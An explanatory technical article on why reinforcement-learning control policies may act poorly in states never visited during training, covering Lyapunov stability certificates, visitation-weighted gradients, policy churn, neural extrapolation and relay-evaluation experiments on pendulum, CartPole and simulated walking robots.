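# Neural policy behavior in states never visited during reinforcement learning, and what it does to stability certificates

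## What must a stability certificate prove about a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. A program tries actions on a system, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Policies are now mostly neural networks. In control theory, a system is stable if it returns to its resting point after a push. A stability certificate is a mathematical proof that the controlled system does so from every state in a specified set. Training exercises the network only in the states it reaches, but the proof must cover the whole set, including states never visited during training.

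### A pendulum with a weak motor

The standard small example is a pendulum that a motor at the pivot must hold upright. Its state x consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity θ̇. The policy π maps each state to an action, here the torque u. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, write the motion as mℓ²θ̈ = mgℓ sin θ − βθ̇ + u, with mass m, length ℓ, gravity g and friction β. Gravity pushes the pendulum away from upright, and pushes harder the further it leans.

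The difficulty of the pendulum problem depends mostly on the torque limit. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) limits the torque to mgℓ/3. At that limit the motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 19.5 degrees of upright, where sin θ is below one third. A pendulum released at rest beyond that angle falls under any policy, and can return to upright only by swinging through the bottom to gather energy. Several earlier papers allowed 8.15·mgℓ, enough to lift the pendulum from any angle without swinging it, so certified regions from the two settings are not directly comparable.

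In discrete time, the physics is a function f that gives the next state x' = f(x, u) from the current state x and torque u. When a policy π chooses the torque, the combined system x' = f(x, π(x)) is called the closed loop. Policies usually act with some randomness during training, but Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) point out in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* that practitioners run only the most likely action after training, so the final closed loop is deterministic.

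An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop maps to itself, conventionally placed at x = 0. A trained policy may not have its equilibrium there. Long and colleagues observe that policies from reinforcement learning often settle near the upright state instead of on it, so they exclude a small ball around the origin from their checks. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the network's output at the goal, so that the policy gives exactly the equilibrium torque there.

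*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the usual definitions of stability. An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that trajectories starting within δ of it stay within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough also converge to it. Both properties are local, and an engineer usually wants to know how far "close enough" extends. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. It depends on both the system and the policy, so changing the policy on the same pendulum can change the region.

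### Lyapunov's one-step test

Checking convergence straight from the definition would mean following infinitely many trajectories for an unlimited time. Lyapunov's method, published in 1892, replaces this with a condition on single steps. One looks for a continuous function V of the state, something like an energy that the controlled system keeps losing, with these properties:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 at every other state
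- V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for a fixed κ between 0 and 1

The last line is the decrease condition. With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10% at every step, so after fifty steps at most about 0.5% of its initial value is left.

The conditions can be useful even if they hold on only part of the state space. Let B, the region of interest, be a closed, bounded box around the equilibrium, and let S be the part of B where V is below some level ρ (a sublevel set of V). Suppose that V is positive on B except at 0, that the decrease condition holds throughout S, and that no single step from S leaves B. Then from any state in S, the next state is in B and V is no larger there, so the next state is also in S. The same argument applies to every later step, so trajectories that start in S never leave it. Such a set is called invariant.

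After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so V tends to zero. For any distance ε > 0, the states in B that are at least ε from the equilibrium form a closed and bounded set, so the continuous function V has a smallest value on that set, which is positive here. Once V drops below that value, the state must be within ε of the equilibrium. This holds for every ε, so every trajectory starting in S converges to the equilibrium, and S lies inside the region of attraction.

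The assumption about leaving the box B is easy to overlook, but it matters because a discrete-time system can step from inside B directly to states that nobody has checked. Yang and colleagues verify this assumption explicitly, and they give an example that can be worked by hand. A point in the plane moves by x' = x + 0.1u under the policy u = −x, so x' = 0.9x. If V is the squared distance from the origin, then V(x') = 0.81·V(x), which satisfies the decrease condition for κ = 0.1 everywhere. No step leaves the square from −1 to 1 on each axis, so the whole square can be certified. Earlier methods used the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the box, here the unit disc, and would have certified only 79 percent of the square for the same policy and V. The certified region, the set of states proved to lie in the region of attraction, therefore depends on the method of proof as well as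 on the policy.

A policy may be stable even if a particular V fails the test, since V can rise for a step or two along a trajectory that eventually converges. Bof and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the closed loop is smooth and all trajectories from a ball converge exponentially fast, then the sum of squared distances from the equilibrium over the next N steps is itself a Lyapunov function on that ball, for N large enough. A suitable V therefore exists in such cases, though it may be hard to find.

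### An average and a claim about every state

Reinforcement learning optimizes something of a different kind. In the formulation that Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, use, the policy should maximize

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, usually below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation E is an average over training episodes, whose first states come from a start distribution and whose later states follow from the policy's own actions. The certificate needs

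V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S.

Suppose two policies agree everywhere except on some patch of states, and episodes under either policy enter the patch with probability zero. Then both policies have the same J. But if S contains the patch, one policy can satisfy the decrease condition while the other violates it. Optimizing J further cannot favor one over the other, so the network's output on the patch is a by-product of fitting it elsewhere.

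A single state where the candidate Lyapunov function V rises matters, even though any one state has probability zero in a continuous space. The dynamics f, the policy π and V are usually continuous, so if V rises at one state, it also rises throughout some small ball around it. A real pendulum can start in that ball even if no training episode did.

The pendulum task in Gymnasium, a widely used collection of training environments, shows how such patches arise. According to Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* documentation, angular velocity ranges over ±8 and torque over ±2. Episodes last 200 steps and start at any angle, but with an angular velocity between −1 and 1, so faster states enter the data only when the policy swings the pendulum up to speed. The reward is −(θ² + 0.1θ̇² + 0.001u²), which is about −6.4 per step when the pendulum passes the top at full speed, so training discourages the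 policy from visiting such states. A certificate for the full range of speeds requires the policy to act properly in those same states.

Sampling more states after training narrows the gap between a claim about the average state and a claim about every state, but does not close it. Long and colleagues tested trained pendulum policies at 10,000 sampled states and found that their decrease condition, a relaxed one that averages V over the next 15 steps, held at all of them. If the sample was uniform, 10,000 passes with no failures support, at 95 percent confidence, the claim that the condition fails on less than about 0.03 percent of the state space. On the pendulum's range of angles and speeds, the condition could still fail in a region about 10 degrees wide and 0.17 radians per second high. The result is good evidence that the policies work, but a proof would have to rule out any such region.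 A verifier is a program that tries to do this by bounding the condition over whole regions at once.

A policy can earn a high return without stabilizing the system, even if no state was left unexplored. Long and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a scalar state evolves by x' = 2x + u at a cost of x² + u² per step. The policy that minimizes the discounted cost stabilizes this system only if the discount factor γ exceeds one third. Below that, the exact optimum over all states lets x grow without bound, because future costs are discounted too heavily to justify the control effort. A failed certificate is therefore not by itself a sign of poor exploration. Kushwaha and Biron state that reinforcement learning comes without closed-loop stability guarantees. They list the validity of certificates under distribution shift, meaning in states distributed differently from the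 training data, among the open problems of Lyapunov methods.

### Four sets of states

The four relevant sets of states are the visited set, the recoverable states, the region of attraction and the certified region. The visited set is the part of the state space that the training data covered. The recoverable states are those from which some admissible control, not necessarily the trained policy's, brings the system to the goal.

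Three of the four sets are nested. The certified region lies inside the region of attraction, by the proof above. The region of attraction lies inside the set of recoverable states, because the policy's own actions are an admissible way to recover. Each set can be much smaller than the one that contains it. Richards and colleagues study a pendulum with limited torque under a fixed linear policy, which falls past a certain angle and never returns upright. A different policy can often recover a fallen pendulum. The trained policies that Long and colleagues examine have a torque limit of only mgℓ/5, and they rock the pendulum back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top. A linear policy that only pushes towards upright would fail from the bottom of the swing.

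Recoverable states are closely related to two sets from viability theory, which studies the states from which a system can stay within given limits. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* defines the capture basin of a target as the points from which some solution reaches it in finite time. If the target is a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium where a stabilizing controller is already known, every point of its capture basin is recoverable. The viability kernel, a weaker notion, is the set of states from which the system can avoid failure for ever, whether or not it reaches a goal.

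Neither set can be determined by checking a single step. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes states where some action avoids immediate failure, but failure still follows within finite time whatever actions come next. The paper's algorithm finds the viability kernel on a grid. It starts with all state-action pairs that do not fail immediately, deletes the pairs that lead outside the current set of states, then deletes the states that have no pairs left, and repeats both deletions until nothing changes.

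The visited set has no fixed place in this nesting. It can contain states from which no control recovers, since early episodes often end in failure, and states that an earlier version of the policy handled but the final one does not. It can also miss large parts of the region of attraction, because a network sometimes acts well in places where it never trained. An exploration gap is a part of the region to be certified that lies outside the visited set, and its effect depends on which of the other sets it falls into. If the system still converges from those states under the final policy, the gap affects only whether convergence can be proved. If the states are recoverable but the policy fails, a better policy would have enlarged the region of attraction. If the states are not recoverable, more training could not have brought them into the region of attraction.

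### Certifying a policy after the fact

In post hoc certification, the policy is frozen and only V remains to be chosen. Richards and colleagues compared three choices of V for a pendulum under one linear policy, so the pendulum behaved identically in every case. They tried a quadratic, a degree-six polynomial and a neural network, and the neural network certified the largest region. The quadratic did worse because its sublevel sets are ellipses, while the true region, which they estimated by simulating forward from a grid of states, is not an ellipse. The polynomial did badly because its construction could not account for the torque limit.

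Reinforcement learning often produces a candidate for V during training: the value function J(x), which in cost terms is the total discounted cost that the policy will run up from x. It satisfies J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(x'), where ℓ(x) is the cost of the present step, so J falls from x to x' exactly when ℓ(x) > (1 − γ)J(x). Because training does not enforce this inequality, Long and colleagues add a trained correction to J and require only that the sum decrease on average over several steps.

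The alternative is joint synthesis, in which the policy and V train together and a state that violates the conditions can lead to changes in either. Yang and colleagues do this. In their abstract, "post-hoc" means that the verifier runs after joint training, not that the policy was fixed beforehand. When Long and colleagues trained pendulum policies jointly with V, moving from a one-step to a three-step decrease condition raised the formally certified area from 42.87 to 89.59. Each run also produced its own policy, so these figures do not separate the effect of a more permissive condition from that of a policy that was easier to certify. For policies already trained by reinforcement learning, the same paper reports only the sampled check, with no formal proof.

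Freezing the policy fixes its region of attraction, so even the best V can certify at most that region. If the policy drives the pendulum away from upright for good from some state in an exploration gap, the sublevel set must exclude that state for any choice of V, along with every other state where V is as high or higher.

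## Why does training fix a policy's behavior only in visited states?

A training algorithm can compare actions only in states that occur in its data, and the policy itself generates most of that data. The visitation distribution describes how often each state occurs. For a policy π and discount factor γ,

d(x) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(xₜ = x),

where P(xₜ = x) is the probability that an episode is in state x at step t (for continuous states, a probability density). The factor 1 − γ makes d sum to one.

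A system whose state is a single number shows how narrow d can become. Let x' = 1.5x + u, where the control u satisfies |u| ≤ 2. Without control, x grows by half at every step. Episodes start uniformly at random in [−1, 1] and end with a large penalty if x leaves that interval. With a reward of −(x² + u²) per step and γ = 0.8, the best policy on the interval is u = −x, which halves the state at every step.

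An untrained policy that outputs roughly zero lets x drift outwards until the episode ends. Once the policy has learned u = −x, about 59 percent of visits are to states within 0.1 of the origin, though only 10 percent of episodes start there. As the policy improves, it generates less data about the states that are hardest to recover from.

### Start ranges and early termination

The standard training tasks start episodes in a small part of the state space. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation gives the ranges below, and its Pendulum page gives the figures for that task.

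| Task and quantity | Start range | Episode continues within | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, angle | ±180° | no limit | ±180° |
| Pendulum, angular velocity | ±1 | no limit | ±8 |
| CartPole, cart position | ±0.05 | ±2.4 | ±4.8 |
| CartPole, cart velocity | ±0.05 | no limit | unbounded |
| CartPole, pole angle | ±0.05 rad (2.9°) | ±12° | ±24° |
| CartPole, pole angular velocity | ±0.05 | no limit | unbounded |

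Pendulum episodes start in one eighth of the state space. CartPole episodes start in about 2 percent of the permitted positions and 24 percent of the permitted angles, or half a percent of the permitted combinations, before counting velocities. The more detailed simulation in Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* perturbs the starting position and velocity at a default scale of only 0.01 and ends the episode once the pole leans more than 0.2 radians.

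Termination limits the visited states more strictly than narrow starting conditions do. In CartPole, the pole may lean to 11 degrees during training, but the policy never acts at 13 degrees, however long it trains, because the episode has already ended. A certificate for all the angles in the table would have to cover twice the range in which the policy ever acted.

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trace the locomotion benchmarks back to model-based control and explain that the narrow range of starting states and the termination conditions were chosen to shape the behavior that emerges. A simulated walker, for instance, starts upright and close to its walking cycle. The paper calls the resulting policies "trajectory centric" because they work along the paths they usually follow and can fail after a small push.

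Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the states that a policy misses into off-policy and unreachable states. Off-policy states are those that the current policy does not reach but another policy could reach from the same starts. Unreachable states are those that no policy can reach from those starts. Fast rotation in Pendulum is an off-policy state for a policy that swings up gently, and more exploration could bring it into the data. Exploration cannot try an action in CartPole with the pole at 13 degrees, because the episode has already ended. Reachability in this sense is unrelated to whether a state is recoverable. For example, a cart that accelerates hard enough can catch a pole at 13 degrees.

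### Visitation as a weight in the gradient

Many algorithms improve a policy by gradient ascent on its expected return J. Write θ for the network's parameters, and π(u|x) for the probability (or density) with which the policy takes action u in state x. The policy gradient theorem states that

∇J = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇log π(u|x) · A(x, u) ],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ, and the expectation runs over states x from the visitation distribution d and actions u from the policy. A(x, u) is the advantage: the extra return from taking u once in state x and following the policy afterwards, compared with following the policy throughout.

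The gradient thus weights each state x by d(x). If d(x) is zero, the policy's behavior in x doesn't affect the gradient. Changing θ also changes d, but the formula contains no derivative of d because the advantage already includes an action's later consequences. In practice, algorithms replace the expectation with an average over sampled steps, as Rajeswaran and colleagues do. A region with ten times as many steps as another contributes ten times as many terms to this average.

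A positive weight may still be too small to affect training. If a region receives one millionth of the visits and steps are treated as independent, a run of a million steps has a 37 percent chance of never visiting it. Successive steps of an episode resemble each other, so the true chance is usually higher.

Some algorithms also learn from old data. They store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. For a deterministic policy, whose output π(x) is a single action, Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the gradient as

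∇J = E[ ∇π(x) · ∂Q(x, u)/∂u ],

with the derivative of Q taken at u = π(x). Here x comes from the replay buffer, and Q, known as the critic, is a second network that estimates the return from taking action u in state x. The weight on a state is now its share of the buffer, which mixes the visitation distributions of many earlier policies. A buffer can therefore preserve states that the current policy no longer visits. It cannot supply a state that no earlier policy visited, and a buffer of limited size usually discards its oldest entries first, which are the ones from the clumsiest and most varied policies.

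Exploration noise widens the range of states visited around the policy's paths, but a good policy counteracts this. In the example above, suppose training adds a random disturbance w of size at most 0.5 to the control u = −x. If x starts in [−1, 1], the next state, 0.5x + w, is also in [−1, 1]. The state therefore never leaves the starting interval, even with noise of up to a quarter of the full control range.

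Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of longer exploration in a small grid world with four rooms, where they could compute the best action in every reachable state. They trained policies for 500,000 steps and varied how long the probability of taking a random action took to fall to its final value, using five durations from 50,000 steps to the full 500,000. The replay buffer was large enough to keep all the experience. Longer exploration raised the fraction of reachable states in which the final policy acted optimally and left the return in training mostly unaffected.

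That last result matters to anyone who judges a policy by its training return. Ignoring the states that an optimal policy never enters is sound if the policy will always start where it started in training, as Weltevrede and colleagues note, but a stability certificate doesn't make that assumption.

### What an update does to other states

All of a neural network's outputs depend on the same parameters, so learning in one state also changes the action in others, including states that no episode has entered. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each state, training would change only the entries for visited states.

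The size of this side effect follows from a short calculation. Take a batch of visited states x₁, x₂, … and let gᵢ be the slope ∂Q/∂u at xᵢ, which indicates whether the action there should go up or down. With step size η, and with the average over the batch absorbed into η, gradient ascent changes the parameters by

Δθ = η Σᵢ ∇π(xᵢ) gᵢ.

For a small step, the action at any state x changes by about ∇π(x) · Δθ. Substituting Δθ gives

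Δπ(x) ≈ η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) gᵢ, where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇π(x) · ∇π(xᵢ).

K is large when the same parameters influence the actions at x and xᵢ in the same way. Tang and Berseth derive this formula for both the policy and the critic, with an error proportional to the square of the parameter change. The task enters the formula only through the slopes gᵢ at visited states, so no term depends on whether the new action at x is good.

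For a policy stored as a table, K(x, xᵢ) is zero unless x and xᵢ are the same state, so an update based on one state doesn't change the action at any other. For a linear policy u = −kx with one parameter k, K(x, xᵢ) is the product x · xᵢ. An update based on the state 0.5 then changes the action at 3 six times as much as the action at 0.5. This change at other states helps if the right policy is linear, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

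Neural networks lie between these cases, and experiments show that updating them has large side effects. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that play Atari games by estimating the value of each action and choosing the action with the highest estimate. After a single update on a batch of 32 steps, the preferred action changed in about 10 percent of states. Even late in training, when the score had stopped improving, it changed in about 5 percent of states per update. The median guess among over 50 practitioners they surveyed was that a 10 percent change would take 1,000 updates.

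To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues then held the distribution of training data fixed, but the changes continued. The changes also continued when the researchers replaced the moving targets of the value estimate with observed returns. They shrank sharply only when the trainable part of the agent was a linear function. The researchers tentatively attribute the changes to noisy updates combined with a network in which every update can affect every state.

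These figures overstate the problem for a control policy in one respect. With a few discrete actions, a tiny change in two nearly equal values can switch the preferred action, whereas a torque changes gradually. The effect still occurs in continuous control. Tang and Berseth found churn, which they define as the change in a network's output on inputs outside the current batch, in three widely used algorithms (PPO, TD3 and SAC).

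PPO limits how far an update may move the policy, but only on the states in the batch. Tang and Berseth point out that the policy can exceed this limit in other states. They penalize changes in the policy's output on a second batch, which reduced churn and raised returns in most of their tests. However, the second batch also comes from the training data, so the penalty does not directly restrain the policy in unvisited states.

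Churn can also help agents explore. Schaul and colleagues found that many of their agents still learned with no random actions after the first 2 percent of training, because the constant changes in policy produced enough variety. A policy may therefore have reached some of the states it visited in training because of churn.

Churn usually does little lasting harm in states that training keeps visiting, because a later batch can correct it. States that the policy visited only early in training get no such correction. Suppose that early CartPole episodes often tip the pole to 10 degrees and the policy learns to right it. Later, the pole rarely leans beyond 2 degrees. Every update still changes the action at the 10-degree state x, by K(x, xᵢ)gᵢ summed over states xᵢ near upright, and no data corrects the change. Tang and Berseth connect churn to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills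 as a network learns new ones.

Rajeswaran and colleagues started some training episodes with the walker lying on the ground so that it would not forget how to get up while it learned to walk. How much forgetting affects ordinary balancing tasks is less clear, since it depends on the particular network's K. But a visit to a state early in training is weak evidence about what the final policy does there.

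### Three networks with the same return

The one-dimensional system makes it possible to follow an unvisited action through training exactly. Write relu(z) for the larger of z and 0, the most common nonlinear unit in neural networks, and consider the policy

u = −x + c · [relu(x − 1) − relu(−x − 1)],

limited to the range ±2. Between −1 and 1 both units output zero, so the policy is u = −x whatever the value of c. The derivative of the output with respect to c is zero there too. Every update therefore leaves c alone, and it ends training at the value that the random initialization gave it. The same holds for the weights inside the two units, so the points at which they switch on do not move either.

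Networks A, B and C have c equal to 0, 1 and 2. Their behavior for negative x mirrors the behavior for positive x.

| Network | c | Control for x above 1 | Next state from x = 1.5 | Converges from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −x, held at −2 from x = 2 onwards | 0.75 | −4 < x < 4 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1.25 | −2 < x < 2 |
| C | 2 | x − 2, held at 2 from x = 4 onwards | 1.75 | −4/3 < x < 4/3 |

Convergence stops at the state where the control is only just enough to hold the system still. For A this is x = 4, where it applies −2 and the next state is 1.5 · 4 − 2 = 4. For B it is x = 2, where it applies −1 and the next state is 1.5 · 2 − 1 = 2. For C, the next state is 2.5x − 2, which equals x at x = 4/3. Under each policy, a state below this point shrinks until it enters [−1, 1], where it halves at every step, while a state above it grows without limit.

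Starting from 1.4, network C moves the state to 1.5, 1.75, 2.375 and then 3.94. Once x passes 2, C's control is positive and pushes the state further out. Even the full control of −2 can't bring the state back from 4 or beyond, so A's region of attraction is the whole set of recoverable states. B's region covers half of that set, and C's covers a third.

All three networks have the same training return because every episode starts in [−1, 1] and stays there, and from a start x each network incurs a discounted cost of 2.5x². More episodes of the same kind would not separate them, and neither would a better optimizer, since u = −x is already the best policy on the interval. The region of convergence depends on c. For c above 2/3, it ends at c/(c − 0.5), which falls from 4 toward 1 as c grows.

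Few of the thousands of parameters in a real network act only outside the data, but the same thing happens with combinations of parameters. Training cannot correct a change in θ that leaves the output the same at all visited states, even if it alters the output elsewhere. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) makes this point with the gradients ∇π(x) that appear in K. It attributes extrapolation failures to inputs whose gradients point in directions that the training data did not cover.

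### What determines the extrapolation

The data alone do not determine a policy's actions in states outside them, and in that sense those actions are arbitrary. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) consider two functions whose typical difference on the training range is ε, and n measurements there with noise of size σ. They prove that no test based on those measurements can identify both functions correctly with a probability above Φ(√n · ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If √n · ε is a tenth of σ, the bound is 52 percent. Networks A, B and C have identical outputs on [−1, 1], so the bound for any two of them is 50 percent, the same as guessing.

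A network's behavior outside its training range is not entirely arbitrary and can depend on the choice of inputs. Aguilar and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture to reproduce sin(x) from samples between −π and π. One received x as its input, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3 percent on the training range. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9 percent for the network given x but stayed at 0.3 percent for the other, because sin x and cos x repeat and the second network never received an unfamiliar value.

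Farama Foundation's Pendulum task builds in the same choice for the angle, one of its two state variables. The policy receives the angle's sine and cosine, so angles a full turn apart give the network the same input. The angular velocity is passed in as a plain number, so the network still has to extrapolate to high speeds not visited in training.

The optimizer also restricts the possibilities. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, use a known result for very wide networks that gradient descent fits to labeled examples. In that limit K stays constant during training, and the final network is

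π(x) = π₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − π₀(X)),

where X and Y are the training inputs and their targets, and π₀ is the network before training. The formula fixes the output at every x, visited or not. It depends on the architecture through K, on the random seed through π₀, and on the data through X and Y. Reinforcement learning has no fixed targets Y, so the formula does not transfer directly, but it shows that the extrapolation has definite causes.

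*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the output of a wide two-layer relu network approaches a straight line along every ray from the origin. The gap between its slope at distance t and its final slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with plain relu networks of other depths and widths, straight lines fitted the outputs just outside the data with R² always above 0.99. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains more generally that, without data beyond the edge of the training data to form new pieces of the function, the outermost piece extends indefinitely, as a sloping line or a constant.

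Xu and colleagues also find that a wide two-layer network extrapolates correctly if the true function is linear and the data surround the origin in every direction. As the number of examples grows, the network learns that function everywhere. The one-dimensional system satisfies both conditions, so a wide relu network trained to imitate u = −x on [−1, 1] would become network A, which has the largest possible region of attraction.

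B and C are still possible for networks outside that regime, and a small change in architecture is enough to produce something like B. Ziomek and colleagues fitted networks to points from a line, a parabola and a sine wave. Beyond the edge of the data, plain ReLU networks continued the local trend, while networks with layer normalization soon leveled off to a constant. Layer normalization rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread. They prove that wide networks with this normalization have bounded outputs on average over initializations, but that a low training loss alone doesn't guarantee such a bound, because some parameter settings fit the data equally well and produce outputs of any size elsewhere.

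Bounding a policy's output does not guarantee stability. Network B's control never exceeds 1, half of what the actuator allows, so it cannot recover from x = 3. Continuing the local trend does not always help either. A linear policy that only pushes towards upright cannot swing up a pendulum with a weak motor. When extrapolation does yield the right action, it is because the architecture happened to suit the system.

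Deep networks that take images or text as input often show another pattern, in which outputs move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets and found this tendency, except with adversarial inputs. The constant was close to the best single answer to give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms largely determined the output.

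This result is compatible with the straight lines of Xu and colleagues, even though a sloping line moves away from any constant, because the two results concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues follow one direction to ever greater distances. The theory of Kang and colleagues covers inputs within a fixed distance of the origin whose internal signals fall outside the directions that the trained weights pick up. A pendulum at an unusual speed is closer to the first case, and a robot that steers by camera in an unfamiliar building is closer to the second.

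Reverting to a constant can be cautious for a classifier. Kang and colleagues built one that could decline to answer, and it declined more often as the images became less like its training data. Reverting to a constant is less helpful in balancing tasks. If the visited states are symmetric around the equilibrium, the best constant action is the average of u = −x over them, which is zero. With zero control, the one-dimensional system diverges from every state except the origin. Kang and colleagues left policy gradient methods and Q-learning to future work, so their results do not show how often a trained controller reverts in this way.

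## How badly do trained policies act in unvisited states?

A fall from an unvisited state counts against a policy only if another policy could have stayed up from there. A simulated robot halfway to the ground will fall whatever its controller does. To distinguish bad actions from states where recovery is impossible, an experiment needs a second policy that succeeds from the same states, or at least does much better. Most of the evidence comes from walking robots and games, because researchers can easily train many policies for them and start them in almost any state.

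### Taking over from another agent

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) made one trained agent take over from another mid-run. They used four simulated walking tasks: Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of task and algorithm. The algorithms were SAC, TD3, PPO and a version of PPO hardened against small errors in the observed state.

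Their test, called relay evaluation, has three steps:

1. One agent, the "stranger", completes 200 runs, and the experimenters keep the 100 with the highest return.
2. They pick five states from each of these runs, all with at least 500 steps still to go.
3. The test agent takes control in each state and passes if the robot stays up for 500 steps.

Every test state is recoverable, because the stranger that reached it went on to finish a good run. Lan and colleagues also restarted the strangers from their own states, and almost none fell. The table gives failure rates in percent for test agents and strangers that used the same algorithm and differed only in their random seed, with the strangers' own failure rates in brackets.

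| Algorithm | Humanoid | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 38.0 (0.9) | 26.9 (0.8) | 32.6 (0.4) | 2.7 (0.6) |
| TD3 | 60.5 (0.6) | 36.9 (0.3) | 19.8 (0.5) | 10.0 (1.1) |
| PPO | 81.6 (3.9) | 70.1 (0.0) | 56.5 (0.9) | 3.5 (1.0) |
| Hardened PPO | 77.0 (0.1) | 76.2 (0.6) | 39.5 (0.0) | 3.8 (1.3) |

Outside Ant, agents failed on a fifth to four fifths of the states that their twins handled almost perfectly. The worst pairing in the study was in Humanoid, where TD3 agents taking over from hardened PPO agents failed on 96.2 percent of states. Tolerance of small observation errors evidently doesn't help much in states far from the familiar ones.

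Results varied widely between pairings, with a standard deviation of 33.9 points for SAC in Humanoid. The ranking of the algorithms is less certain than the overall result. Lan and colleagues suggest that SAC did best because its objective rewards varied actions, but they also trained SAC and TD3 for three million steps and PPO for only one million.

To find out why the agents failed, the paper compares states sampled from the runs of six good Humanoid agents, two each from SAC, TD3 and PPO. It projects the states onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar states close together. The six agents' states formed almost separate clusters, even for agents that shared an algorithm. Each agent had learned to hold its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent that takes over has to shift the robot from the previous agent's posture to its own without losing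 balance. Most failures came quickly. SAC agents in Humanoid failed within 50 steps in 21.1 percent of takeovers, within 100 steps in 30.7 percent, and within 500 steps in 38.0 percent.

These clusters show only the states that finished agents visit, a narrower set than the states they visited during training. An early version of an agent may well have passed through another agent's postures and later forgotten how to handle them. But discarding old experience does not seem to be the main cause of the failures. When Lan and colleagues let SAC keep all three million steps in its replay buffer, the failure rate in Humanoid fell only from 38.0 to 34.1 percent, and in Walker2d it rose from 26.9 to 41.3 percent.

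The simulator ends a run when the robot's height or angle leaves a set range, which might be too strict a definition of falling. Lan and colleagues therefore repeated the Humanoid test for SAC without ending runs early, and counted a run as a failure only if its return stayed below 500 (a normal run's return is about 2,800). Under this definition the failure rate was 30.6 percent, so perhaps a fifth of the recorded falls were stumbles the agent recovered from.

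The choice of strangers matters more. When the strangers were SAC agents trained with randomly chosen settings, the SAC failure rate in Humanoid dropped from 38.0 to 16.6 percent. Lan and colleagues think that some of these strangers moved more slowly, which made their states easier to take over. The 81.6 percent failure rate for PPO therefore applies to states reached by other fast, successful runners. PPO's failure rate across all recoverable states could be higher or lower.

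Later work on robot manipulation found a similar gap. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested six robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. All six succeeded in at least 85.17 percent of trials from the standard starting states. When started partway through an execution that had gone off course, the best policy succeeded in 64.40 percent. A deviation can also undo part of the task, so the drop reflects both poor actions and harder starting points. The policies also may not have been trained with reinforcement learning.

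### Starting from unusual poses

Relay evaluation covers only states that some other agent passes through. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, instead widened the start distribution. They drew each joint angle uniformly from a fraction κ of that joint's full range. At κ = 1 the robot can start in any pose its joints allow, and κ = 0 is the usual, almost fixed pose. They trained TD3 policies from the narrow start and tested them at larger κ. For comparison, they trained other policies at the same κ as the test. The table gives average returns.

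| Robot | κ in the test | Trained from narrow starts | Trained at the test's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 199 | 1,793 |
| Walker2D | 0.7 | 61 | 1,256 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 10 | 585 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,287 | 1,623 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 397 | 995 |
| Ant | 1 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,118 | 2,002 |

At κ = 0.5, Walker2D policies with matched training achieved nine times the return of narrowly trained ones when both started from the same distribution of poses. Some of those poses may be impossible to recover from, but that affects both groups equally, so it cannot explain the difference. The gap grows steadily with distance from the training poses. Narrowly trained Hopper policies achieved 79 percent of the matched policies' return at κ = 0.2 and 40 percent at κ = 0.4.

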